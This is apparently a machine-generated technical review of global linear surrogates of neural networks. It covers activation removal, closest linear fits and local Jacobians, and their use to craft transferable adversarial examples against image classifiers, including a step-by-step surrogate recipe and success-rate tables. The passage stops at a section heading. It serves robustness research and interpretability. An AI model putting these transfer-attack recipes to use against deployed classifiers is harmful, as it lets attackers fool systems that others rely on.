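# Global linear surrogates of neural networks: how to build them, attack with them and interpret networks through them

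## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and the idea that networks are nearly linear

A global linear surrogate is a linear model used in place of a trained neural network for every input. The network is nonlinear, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on all the other pixels. The surrogate ignores that dependence and multiplies every input by the same matrix, sometimes adding a fixed vector. Researchers build one either by removing the network's nonlinear parts or by fitting the linear function closest to it. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, with some on graph data. Much of it grew out of the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong.

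### Layers, activations and the collapse into one matrix

An image classifier takes a list of numbers x, one per pixel (three per pixel for colour), and returns a score for each class. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and ten classes. Between pixels and scores the network alternates two operations. It multiplies by a matrix of weights learned in training, and then applies a simple nonlinear function σ, the activation, to each resulting number separately. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, describe a network with d weight matrices in this way. Apart from a difference in notation, their formula is

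f(x) = W_d σ(… σ(W_1 x)).

The usual activation is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(u) = max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero.

Without σ, the formula becomes W_d … W_2 W_1 x. A product of matrices is a matrix, so the whole network reduces to a single linear layer. Real layers also add a constant vector, the bias, but they still merge, because W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 equals Wx + b, with W = W_2 W_1 and b = W_2 b_1 + b_2. (Such a map is strictly affine, but the literature calls it linear.) *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) checks this numerically by sending the same random data through two linear layers and through the single merged layer. The outputs agree to within 1.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes the merged model as rank-constrained, which makes it slightly less flexible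 than a linear model chosen from scratch. For example, if one hidden layer has only 20 units, everything passes through 20 numbers, so the product matrix has rank at most 20.

Deleting a network's activation functions always yields a linear model, but that model need not resemble the network. For example, a network with one input and two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), returns |x| if its output adds them. Without the ReLUs, it returns x − x, which is zero for every input.

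Modern classifiers often also use batch normalisation and max-pooling. Batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer, adds no nonlinearity once training is over, because its statistics are then fixed and act as ordinary weights (Armenta, 2026, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*). Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, is nonlinear even when the ReLUs are removed.

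### Logits, loss and the input gradient

The raw class scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so raising one logit by an amount a multiplies the odds of that class against any other by exp(a). The loss measures how wrong the prediction is. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class y. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

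To do so, the attacker needs the input gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), which gives the rate at which the loss grows as each pixel brightens. Backpropagation computes all these rates in one backward pass. In a ReLU network the gradient varies from input to input, because each unit passes the gradient back only for inputs that activate it. The gradient of a linear score w·x is w for every input.

### Adversarial examples and transfer

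Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used an optimiser to find the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. For AlexNet, a photograph classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, with pixel values between 0 and 1. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable.

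Later work mostly fixes the size of the change in advance. The attacker looks for the most damaging perturbation within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single input value. Most experiments in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used budgets of at most 16/255 (about 0.063), because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

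The difficulty of the search depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the white-box assumptions very strong and says the main reason to study them is to test against worst-case adversaries.

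An attacker who lacks access to the victim model's weights can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and then feed the altered input to the victim. If the victim also misclassifies it, the example has transferred. The success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the victim misclassifies.

Szegedy and colleagues found in their first experiments that adversarial examples transfer between models, and some of their surrogates were linear. They trained linear classifiers on MNIST pixels, made adversarial examples for them, and tested these on two networks with hidden layers. Examples from the most heavily regularised linear classifier fooled the networks 48.1% and 47% of the time, while Gaussian noise about twice as large fooled them 5% and 4.3% of the time. The linear classifiers are harder to compare with one another because their examples had different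 amounts of distortion. The examples with the least distortion, 0.062 against 0.14 for the most regularised classifier, fooled the same networks only 2% and 3.9% of the time, so the difference could come from a better direction, a larger perturbation, or both.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used a linear surrogate to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They sent 800 queries to the classifiers, trained a logistic regression (a linear score turned into a probability) on the answers, and made adversarial examples against it. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of these examples and Google's misclassified 88.94%. In their separate MNIST comparison, however, deep networks were the hardest models to fool, and examples made on other kinds of model fooled them at most 38.27% of the time.

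### Why a linear score is easy to attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks fail on these examples because they are too linear. The first guess had been nearly the opposite, that the networks are so highly nonlinear that pockets of error lie next to every image.

Their argument starts from a single linear score, w·x. Add a perturbation η and the score becomes w·x + w·η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the largest increase comes from pushing every input by the full ε in the direction of its own weight, η = ε·sign(w). The score then rises by ε times the sum of the |w_i|. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, that is εmn. (Reverse the signs to lower the score by as much.)

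For an MNIST-sized input with n = 784, a budget of ε = 0.1 and an average |w| of 0.05, the shift in the score is 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. The average pixel contributes only 0.005. If the score is the log-odds of a two-class model, the full shift lowers the model's confidence in a prediction from 95% to 27%.

Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less, because the contributions of different pixels mostly cancel. If each pixel moves by 0.1 up or down at random, the expected shift is zero. If all the weights also have size 0.05, the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784, or 0.14, which is 28 times smaller than the 3.92 from aligned changes. The shift from aligned changes grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the typical shift from random changes grows only with its square root. This is why a network can classify an image correctly under heavy noise and still misclassify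 it after a faint perturbation with the right signs.

The shift depends on the sum of the |w_i|, and the number of inputs n is only a rough guide to that sum. The shift grows with n only if the average weight stays the same size. A classifier for larger images may spread a similar total weight over more pixels, and then the shift does not grow.

The effect is easy to produce in actual linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell MNIST 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The signed perturbation raised the error to 99% at ε = 0.25. This perturbation is large, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the altered ones easily.

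### From the linear argument to gradient attacks

A deep network has no single w, but it has an input gradient, and Goodfellow and colleagues put that in its place. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as if it were linear around x and takes one signed step of full size:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this attack fooled a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, 89.4% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence for their explanation. They also pointed out that designers deliberately make ReLU and maxout networks behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. The explanation is disputed, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured more nonlinearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

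Three later attacks take many small steps, so that they can follow the loss where it bends.

- I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method", repeats the FGSM step with a small step size α and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step it clips every pixel back to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range.
- PGD (projected gradient descent) uses the same step and projects the result back into the allowed set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from random points within the budget; the many runs ended at similar loss values, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.
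- MI-FGSM adds momentum. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running sum g of past gradients: at each step they multiply g by a decay factor μ, add the current gradient scaled to unit size, and move by α·sign(g). With μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM.

On a two-class linear model, the extra steps of I-FGSM would make no difference, because the sign of the gradient is the same everywhere and ten steps of ε/10 end exactly where one step of ε does. Any gap between FGSM and I-FGSM on the model under attack is therefore a sign of curvature within the budget. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran the attacks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks, then tested the resulting images on other networks. The table gives success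 rates in per cent.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

Following the surrogate's curvature raises success on ResNet-50 from 49.2% to 99.6% in the first column, which means that ResNet-50 is far from linear over this range. It also lowers success on every victim shown in the other columns. Dong and colleagues found the same drop in ten of twelve pairings of ordinarily trained networks. They attribute it to overfitting, in which the iterative attack settles into a local maximum specific to one model. Momentum reduces some of this overfitting. If that explanation is right, much of the fine curvature is specific to the individual network, and the structure that networks share is coarser.

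### The conjecture that networks share a linear model

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested what the shared part might be. Under their linear view, a perturbation works if it points broadly along the gradient of the loss and is long enough. It need not reach a precise point, so an example that fools one model has a fair chance of fooling another. This doesn't explain why different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. To explain that, they conjectured that networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same training set. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data because it generalises. Networks that resemble it would have approximately those weights, and a perturbation aligned with them would transfer from one network to another.

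The conjecture concerns a linear classifier trained directly on the data, whereas a global linear surrogate is derived from the network's weights or outputs, so the two may differ. Still, the conjecture suggests that such a surrogate could be useful for attacks, since perturbations computed on a model that kept only the common linear part should transfer well. Guo and colleagues noted that there was little evidence for the conjecture in large networks, and explored it by removing some of the activations from the model on which they computed their attacks. Other explanations of transfer don't assume a shared linear model. Dong and colleagues, for instance, attribute transfer to similar decision boundaries around each data point.

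Robustness testers use a linear surrogate's gradients to estimate how well a classifier withstands an attacker who has never seen its weights. A surrogate that produces weak attacks would make the classifier look safer than it is. The surrogate can classify badly, as long as the signs of its gradient often match those of the classifier's gradient. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, read the surrogate's coefficients instead. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) look for features of the model itself while assuming as little as possible about its data. Their linear approximation to a digit classifier has one coefficient per pixel for each class, so they can display each class's coefficients as an image. These images describe the network only if the surrogate's outputs stay close to the network's.

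## Linear approximation at one input and over all inputs

Near any one image, a network is roughly linear, and FGSM relies on this. The local linear approximation changes from image to image, whereas a global linear surrogate uses the same linear function for all of them. The two approaches can produce opposite perturbations, even for a network with only two hidden units.

### The Jacobian and the ReLU mask

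Local linearisation replaces a network f near an input x by its first-order Taylor expansion,

f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + J(x)r.

Here r is a change to the input, and J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. For an MNIST classifier it has ten rows, one per class, and 784 columns, one per pixel. Each row is the input gradient of one logit.

On a given input, every ReLU either passes its number through, with slope 1, or outputs zero, with slope 0. This pattern of ones and zeros is the ReLU mask. Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, put the mask of each layer on the diagonal of a matrix S(x). The chain rule then gives

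J(x) = W_d S_{d−1}(x) W_{d−1} … S_1(x) W_1.

Without the masks, this is W_d … W_1, the matrix of the network with its activations deleted. In a residual block, which adds its input to its output, the mask affects only the weighted branch. Guo and colleagues give the derivative of such a block as the identity plus a product of two weight matrices with the mask between them.

Only the masks in this formula depend on x, so wherever they stay the same, J is constant and the network is exactly affine. Within each of these linear regions, the input to each ReLU is an affine function of x, so the condition that it keep its sign is a linear inequality. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) prove in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* that the inputs satisfying all these inequalities form a convex polyhedron. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes listing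 all the regions as impractical for real networks, because their number can grow exponentially with depth.

At a border, one unit switches on or off, and J usually jumps. The network's output doesn't jump, because the unit switches where its own output is zero. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) assumes that neighbouring regions always have different slopes. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes an exception when a whole layer outputs zero, since earlier units can then switch without affecting the result.

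Current language models use smooth activations and attention, so they are not exactly linear in any region. But Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found matrices that reproduce such a model's output on one text with a relative error of about one in a million. The method holds part of each nonlinear operation at its current value and differentiates the rest. Take the Swish activation, u·sigmoid(u), at u = 1. Holding the sigmoid at 0.73 gives 0.73u, which has the right value at u = 1 but a slope of 0.73 instead of the true 0.93. Such a matrix can break one output down into contributions from the input, but it does not predict how changing the input would change the output. Golden notes that the match fails even for inputs very close to the original and that every text needs its own matrices.

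### How far a local map reaches

The linear regions of trained networks are tiny. If z is the input to a ReLU, the distance from x to the border where that unit switches is |z|/‖∇z‖, with both terms evaluated at x. The smallest of these distances is the radius of the largest ball around x in which the mask stays constant. Lee and colleagues computed this radius for a fully connected MNIST classifier with 98% accuracy. The median over the 10,000 test digits was about 0.0006, and each digit lay in a different region. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 moves the input a Euclidean distance of 2.8, thousands of times the median radius.

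They also trained networks with a penalty that pushes the borders away from the data. This raised the median radius to about 0.009 at the same accuracy, and to about 0.03 with accuracy one percentage point lower. Even the larger radius is about a hundredth the length of that perturbation.

Crossing many borders matters because J can change a lot along the way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* measured gradients along the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. They differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average, though a few images with very small gradients could account for much of that average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along such lines.

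The length of the perturbation also matters, even within a fixed budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) compared the actual loss after a perturbation with its linear prediction, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. Setting some of the pixel changes to zero shortened the perturbation without reducing its largest entry. The error of the linear prediction depended strongly on the length, and it was much higher for FGSM perturbations than for random ones, so FGSM tends to step in a direction where its own approximation is poor.

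### Replacing the mask with fixed slopes

A global linear surrogate can take either the raw inputs or the feature vectors that enter a chosen layer. One way to build it is activation removal, which replaces chosen activation functions with the identity. Guo and colleagues call this linear substitution (LinS). They contrast it with Taylor expansion, which is local, and describe it as "a global approximation which is identical for different network inputs".

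The local and global linear approximations are easiest to compare in a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Both have a matrix of the form W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with one slope per hidden unit.

- Local linearisation takes the slopes from the mask: 1 for units that are active at x, and 0 for the others.
- Activation removal sets every slope to 1.
- The closest linear fit is the affine function with the smallest mean squared error. For Gaussian inputs, its slope for each unit is the share of inputs on which that unit is active.

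Belrose and Rigg give the share of inputs on which a unit is active as Φ(μ/σ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the number entering the unit and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The approximations also have different constant terms, but these do not affect the gradient of a score.

The direction of an attack depends only on the relative sizes of the slopes. If all units are active equally often, the closest fit is a scaled-down copy of the removal surrogate, so both give the same signs. This happens, for instance, when the network has no biases and the Gaussian inputs are centred on zero, because every unit is then active half the time. The two surrogates diverge when some units are almost always active and others almost never are, because removal gives full weight to them all.

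With more hidden layers, the local approximation still has masks between the weight matrices, and removing the ReLUs still leaves the masks out. But the masks can't simply be replaced by the share of inputs on which each unit is active, because units in different layers tend to switch together, so the average of a product of masks is not the product of their averages. Linear backpropagation is a hybrid that keeps the ReLUs in the forward pass and sets their slopes to 1 in the backward pass.

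### An example with two hidden units

Consider the network

f(x) = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 1) − ReLU(0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 1),

and suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent, each with a standard normal distribution.

At (0, 0), the two ReLUs receive 1 and −1. Only the first unit is active, so the gradient is (0.6, 0.8). At (2, 0), they receive 2.2 and 0.6, so both units are active and the gradient is (0.6 − 0.8, 0.8 + 0.6) = (−0.2, 1.4). At (−2, 0), both units are off and the gradient is zero.

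Removing the ReLUs gives coefficients of (−0.2, 1.4) at every input. The closest linear fit instead scales each unit's coefficients by the fraction of inputs on which that unit is active, which is Φ(1) = 84% for the first and Φ(−1) = 16% for the second. Its coefficients are therefore 0.84 × (0.6, 0.8) − 0.16 × (0.8, −0.6), or about (0.38, 0.77), and its intercept is 1.

The last column of the table gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) when each formula is used to approximate f over all inputs. FVU is the mean squared error divided by the variance of f, so always predicting the mean of f would give an FVU of 100%.

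| Linear model | Formula | Signs that raise it | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, at (0, 0) | 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 1 | (+, +) | 17% |
| Local, at (2, 0) | −0.2x₁ + 1.4x₂ + 2 | (−, +) | 222% |
| Local, at (−2, 0) | 0 | none | 222% |
| Activation removal | −0.2x₁ + 1.4x₂ + 2 | (−, +) | 222% |
| Closest linear fit | 0.38x₁ + 0.77x₂ + 1 | (+, +) | 11% |

Activation removal does badly because it treats the second unit as always on, although that unit is off for 84% of inputs. Part of the error comes from the constant term, which makes the output too high by 1 on average. Correcting the constant only lowers the FVU to 100%, no better than the constant guess. A local expansion can be a fair global model if its region is typical, as the region around (0, 0) is.

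Suppose an attacker wants to raise f and may change each coordinate by at most ε. The attacker would raise x₂ under every model with a nonzero slope, but would raise x₁ under the closest fit and lower it under activation removal. To lower f, the attacker would reverse both changes. The next table gives the true change in f for ε = 0.1 at one point in each of the network's four regions.

| Input | Share of inputs in its region | Change from (+, +) | Change from (−, +) |
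|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 71% | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| (2, 0) | 13% | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| (−2, 0) | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −2) | 3% | −0.02 | +0.14 |

The local gradient picks the better column wherever it is not zero. The closest fit picks the better column at (0, 0) but gets only three quarters of the possible gain at (2, 0), and at (0, −2), in the rarest region, it moves f the wrong way. Activation removal picks the better column at (2, 0) and (0, −2) but gets only a seventh of the possible gain at (0, 0), in the region that holds most of the inputs. These rankings depend on the biases, which make one unit active often and the other rarely, so they don't carry over to trained networks in general.

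At (−2, 0) the local gradient is zero, so an attacker can't get a direction from it but can still get one from a global surrogate. With a larger budget of ε = 0.5, a step along the signs of the closest fit's coefficients raises f from 0 to 0.5. A step along the signs from activation removal would have no effect until ε exceeded 1.

### Errors near one input and across all inputs

The error of a local linearisation vanishes as r shrinks, and in a ReLU network it is zero until the input reaches the first border between linear regions. Moving right from (0, 0) in the example, the linearisation is exact up to x₁ = 1.25, where the second unit switches on. At x₁ = 2 it gives 2.2, whereas the network returns 1.6. The error of the closest fit need not vanish as r shrinks. At (−2, 0), the fit returns 0.24 instead of 0.

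No choice of coefficients can remove this error everywhere. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that however well a simple model fits a network in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the worst-case error of the best model of the same type. For linear models of the two-unit example, that worst-case error is infinite because the inputs cover the whole plane. The mean error over a stated distribution of inputs is therefore a more useful measure of a global linear surrogate than its largest error.

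In *How to Explain Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021) hold explanations to the stricter standard of a small error on every input. They meet it with a piecewise linear function, whose matrix changes from one region of inputs to another, instead of a single linear map. In a classifier of clothing images, they replaced each sigmoid, a smooth activation, with a function made of five straight pieces, and accuracy went from 88.44% to 88.51%.

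For an attacker, the direction a linear approximation gives matters more than these errors. A local gradient depends on one network's decision boundaries near one image, which helps against that network but may not help against another. A global surrogate gives a direction that is not tied to those boundaries.

Perturbations can differ between images even though the matrix W is fixed. For the cross-entropy loss, the surrogate's input gradient is Wᵀ(p − e_y), where p holds the predicted probabilities and e_y has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. The label and the probabilities determine how the rows of W combine, so with ten classes the gradient's signs can vary between images. With two classes, the signs either all stay the same or all reverse.

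### Smoothed gradients and LIME

Some methods for explaining individual predictions fall between taking the gradient at one input and fitting a linear model over all inputs. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over random points around x, and C-LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs at such points by least squares. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proved that the two methods converge to the same coefficients if they draw their points from the same Gaussian. These coefficients are Σ⁻¹Cov(a, f(a)), where a is a random point from the Gaussian and Σ is its covariance matrix.

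Belrose and Rigg's closest linear fit has the same formula, but their distribution describes the whole dataset instead of a cloud around one input. For Gaussian data, the coefficients of this fit are therefore the average of all the local gradients. If an attacker with a small budget must use the same perturbation on every input, the signs of these coefficients give the perturbation that raises a score most on average. In the two-unit example, (+, +) raises f by about 1.15ε on average and (−, +) by about 0.39ε.

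The width of the cloud determines how local the result is. Han and colleagues show that the coefficients approach the gradient as the width goes to zero. Around (2, 0) in the example, a cloud with standard deviation 0.1 gives almost exactly the local gradient, (−0.2, 1.4), while one with standard deviation 1 gives (0.01, 1.22), which flips the sign of the coefficient for x₁. Wider clouds also make the coefficients more stable from one input to the next. Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper bound on the coefficients' rate of change that is inversely proportional to the standard deviation.

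The original LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), uses coarser features. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels and greys out random selections of patches. It then fits a linear model with few nonzero coefficients to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to samples that resemble the original. Each coefficient measures the effect of hiding a patch, so an attacker cannot use it as the gradient for a pixel. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on models without gradients, such as random forests. But each image needs a new fit, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features important near one input may not be important globally, or the reverse.

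### Linearity in the weights

Work on the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing how networks train, also uses linearised networks, but there the variable is the weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, expand the network around its initial weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇_θ f(x; θ₀)(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is linear in the change of weights but usually not in x. For a single unit ReLU(wx) with a positive initial weight, the expansion equals wx for positive x and zero for negative x, so it is linear in w but still has a kink at x = 0.

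The linear approximation in the weights becomes exact as the layers grow infinitely wide, because the weights then stay close to their initial values during training. A network with its activations removed is instead linear in its inputs but not in its weights, since its output contains products of weights from different layers. A wide network can therefore train almost like a linear model and still have no accurate global linear surrogate.

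## Making a linear surrogate by removing activations

Removing activations from a trained network is easy, but every later layer then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, and the network usually classifies much less accurately. Most of the work is in recovering the lost accuracy while keeping the network linear. Guo and colleagues did this to an image classifier and measured how well attacks computed on the result transfer to other models.

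### The procedure

1. Split the network f into a front h and a tail g, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). The front turns pixels into features, and the tail turns features into class scores.
2. Replace every ReLU in g with the identity. The new tail g′ keeps the weights of g.
3. Measure the accuracy of the new network, f′(x) = g′(h(x)), on ordinary images.
4. Fine-tune f′ on the original classification task to recover some of the lost accuracy.
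5. Save the network after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and stop early, because long fine-tuning makes its perturbations transfer less well.

The attacker then runs FGSM or I-FGSM on f′ as on any other model.

If nothing else in the tail is nonlinear, it collapses into one matrix A and one constant vector c, so that f′(x) = A·h(x) + c. The surrogate is linear in the features of h but not in the pixels. The gradient of its loss with respect to the input is J_h(x)ᵀAᵀ(p − e_y), where J_h is the Jacobian of the front and p − e_y is the predicted probabilities minus the true label. A is the same for every image, but J_h changes from image to image because it contains ReLU masks. A surrogate that is linear in the pixels requires removing every activation in the network.

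Retraining can reduce much of the error caused by removing the activations. In the two-unit network of the previous section, retraining the linear version to minimize the squared error against the original outputs would give the closest linear fit and cut the unexplained variance from 222% to 11%. Fine-tuning on class labels instead moves the tail towards the linear function of the features that classifies best, which is not necessarily the one that best approximates f.

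### VGG-19 with its last ReLUs removed

Guo and colleagues used VGG-19, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. The network's accuracy was 93.34%. They removed all the ReLUs from its last two blocks, which in the standard design hold eight of the sixteen convolutional layers. Later layers work on smaller feature maps, so those eight contain only about 41,000 of the network's 303,000 ReLUs, or 14%. They take in 4 × 4 × 256 = 4,096 features, so if the tail of the network, from these layers onward, were fully linear, it would be a 10 × 4,096 matrix. The standard VGG-19 also ends each block with max-pooling, so unless Guo and colleagues replaced it, the tail is only piecewise linear, although they call it purely linear.

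The victims were three networks of other designs: a wide residual network (WRN), a ResNeXt and a DenseNet, each about 96% accurate. The budget was ε = 0.03, a little under 8/255. The test used 5,000 images that every victim classified correctly. I-FGSM took 100 steps of 1/255. The table gives success rates in per cent for three versions of the surrogate against these victims and the original VGG-19.

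| Attack | Surrogate | VGG-19 (original) | WRN | ResNeXt | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Original network | 66.68 | 39.52 | 42.36 | 39.86 |
| FGSM | ReLUs removed | 45.00 | 28.70 | 30.96 | 27.42 |
| FGSM | Removed, best fine-tuning | 82.28 | 55.38 | 57.60 | 55.50 |
| I-FGSM | Original network | 99.96 | 64.32 | 64.82 | 61.92 |
| I-FGSM | ReLUs removed | 90.86 | 76.70 | 77.44 | 75.02 |
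| I-FGSM | Removed, best fine-tuning | 99.66 | 91.36 | 92.62 | 90.44 |

Removing activations without fine-tuning raises I-FGSM's success rate on all three victim models by about 13 percentage points, and the best fine-tuning adds about 15 more. Removing them lowers FGSM's success rate by 11 or 12 points, but fine-tuning then raises it above its original level.

One possible reason why removal hurts FGSM but helps I-FGSM is that the damaged network gives a poor gradient at the clean image. I-FGSM can recover from this bad start in its later steps, but FGSM takes only one step. On WRN, going from one step to a hundred adds 25 points for the original network and 48 points for the network without its late ReLUs.

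A single step along the fine-tuned surrogate's gradient also fools the original VGG-19 more often than a step along VGG-19's own gradient (82.28% against 66.68%). A NeurIPS reviewer of Guo and colleagues' paper asked how an attack computed on a different model could beat a white-box attack. It can because a single step along the local gradient is a weak white-box attack, and another direction can do better over the whole perturbation budget. I-FGSM already fools VGG-19 99.96% of the time, which leaves almost no room for such a gain.

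### When to stop fine-tuning

The modified network produced more transferable examples than the original from the first epoch of fine-tuning onwards. Success with I-FGSM peaked near epoch 80, just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, and then declined. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. The fully converged network still did better than the original, so missing the peak loses only part of the benefit.

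The "best fine-tuning" rows come from the epoch with the highest success rates on the victims. A real attacker could not choose the epoch this way, and Guo and colleagues, who call the choice impractical, give these figures only for reference. The 91.36% on WRN is therefore an upper limit for this recipe. A tester can instead choose the epoch by attacking a spare model and keep the real victim for the final measurement, although the epoch that works best on the spare model may not work best on the victim.

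Guo and colleagues also trained the network without its late ReLUs from random weights. Its adversarial examples fooled the three victims about as often as those from the converged fine-tuned network, and it too was a better surrogate than the original VGG-19. Part of the gain therefore comes from the linear tail itself, regardless of the initial weights. For the network trained from scratch, the original VGG-19 was as hard to fool as any other victim, but examples from the fine-tuned network fooled it much more often. Fine-tuning evidently preserves much of the function the network had before the ReLUs were removed.

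They also fine-tuned the linear tail while keeping h frozen. Success again rose at first, but then it declined for longer and ended below the unmodified VGG-19's. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the network's lower capacity when h cannot change. The frozen features had developed to feed eight more nonlinear layers, and a linear tail can do less with them. Early stopping matters much more if an analyst wants to keep h unchanged, for instance to study its features.

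All of these runs used one source network and one dataset. A reviewer objected that the choice of source model matters in transfer attacks. Guo and colleagues report results for other source models, but only for linear backpropagation, which does not change the forward pass.

### The trade-off between linearity and accuracy

Guo and colleagues found that removing more ReLUs, which makes the surrogate more linear, doesn't always improve transfer. Each removal also changes the function that the network computes. A surrogate that predicts badly has input gradients unlike those of a victim that predicts well, so its perturbations push in directions that have little effect on the victim's output. The FGSM results after removal alone show this.

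The original VGG-19 was an accurate classifier but a worse surrogate than the network with a linear tail, so good predictions are not sufficient either. The best surrogate lies somewhere between the two extremes, at a point that depends on how much each removal reduces accuracy. Guo and colleagues plot the test loss of the modified networks but do not give their accuracies, so their experiment does not show how large the reduction is. Researchers who remove activations for other reasons have measured it in detail.

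### How many activations a trained network needs

Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023), in *Nonlinear Advantage*, let training decide which activations to remove. They replaced each ReLU with a PReLU, which leaves positive inputs alone and multiplies negative ones by a slope α. With α = 0 it is an ordinary ReLU, and with α = 1 it is the identity. Each channel, meaning one feature map of a layer, had its own slope. They then trained the finished network for a further, shorter period and added to the loss the penalty

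ω Σ |1 − αᵢ|^0.5,

which pushes the slopes towards 1. A larger ω removes more activations. Once a slope came within 0.01 of 1, they fixed it there.

This procedure leaves most layers with a mixture of linear and nonlinear channels, so counting layers is a poor way to measure how nonlinear the resulting network is. The paper instead measures the average number of activations that remain along random paths from input to output. Where a skip connection bypasses a block, the average weights both routes equally.

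By this measure, a trained network needs little nonlinearity. A ResNet-56, which has 56 layers and skip connections, kept 90.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an average of 2.7 activations per path, compared with 92.7% for the full network. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, it kept 67.64% with 3.1 activations per path, compared with 69.9%. As activations were removed, accuracy stayed high over a wide range and then collapsed. Harder datasets needed more activations per path, while the depth of the original network made little difference.

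The timing of the removal also matters. On CIFAR-100, the partly linear ResNet-56 reached 68.3% accuracy in another run, while networks trained from random weights with the same activations missing reached only 66.8%. Without skip connections, the gap was much larger, at 54.8% against 45.3%. On CIFAR-10 there was no such gap. This suggests that many activations help a network to learn a hard task but do little once it has learned it, which is a reason to remove them from a trained network instead of training a partly linear one. It also fits the result of Guo and colleagues, whose two kinds of network were equally good surrogates on CIFAR-10, although they measured transfer and not accuracy.

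### Removing whole layers

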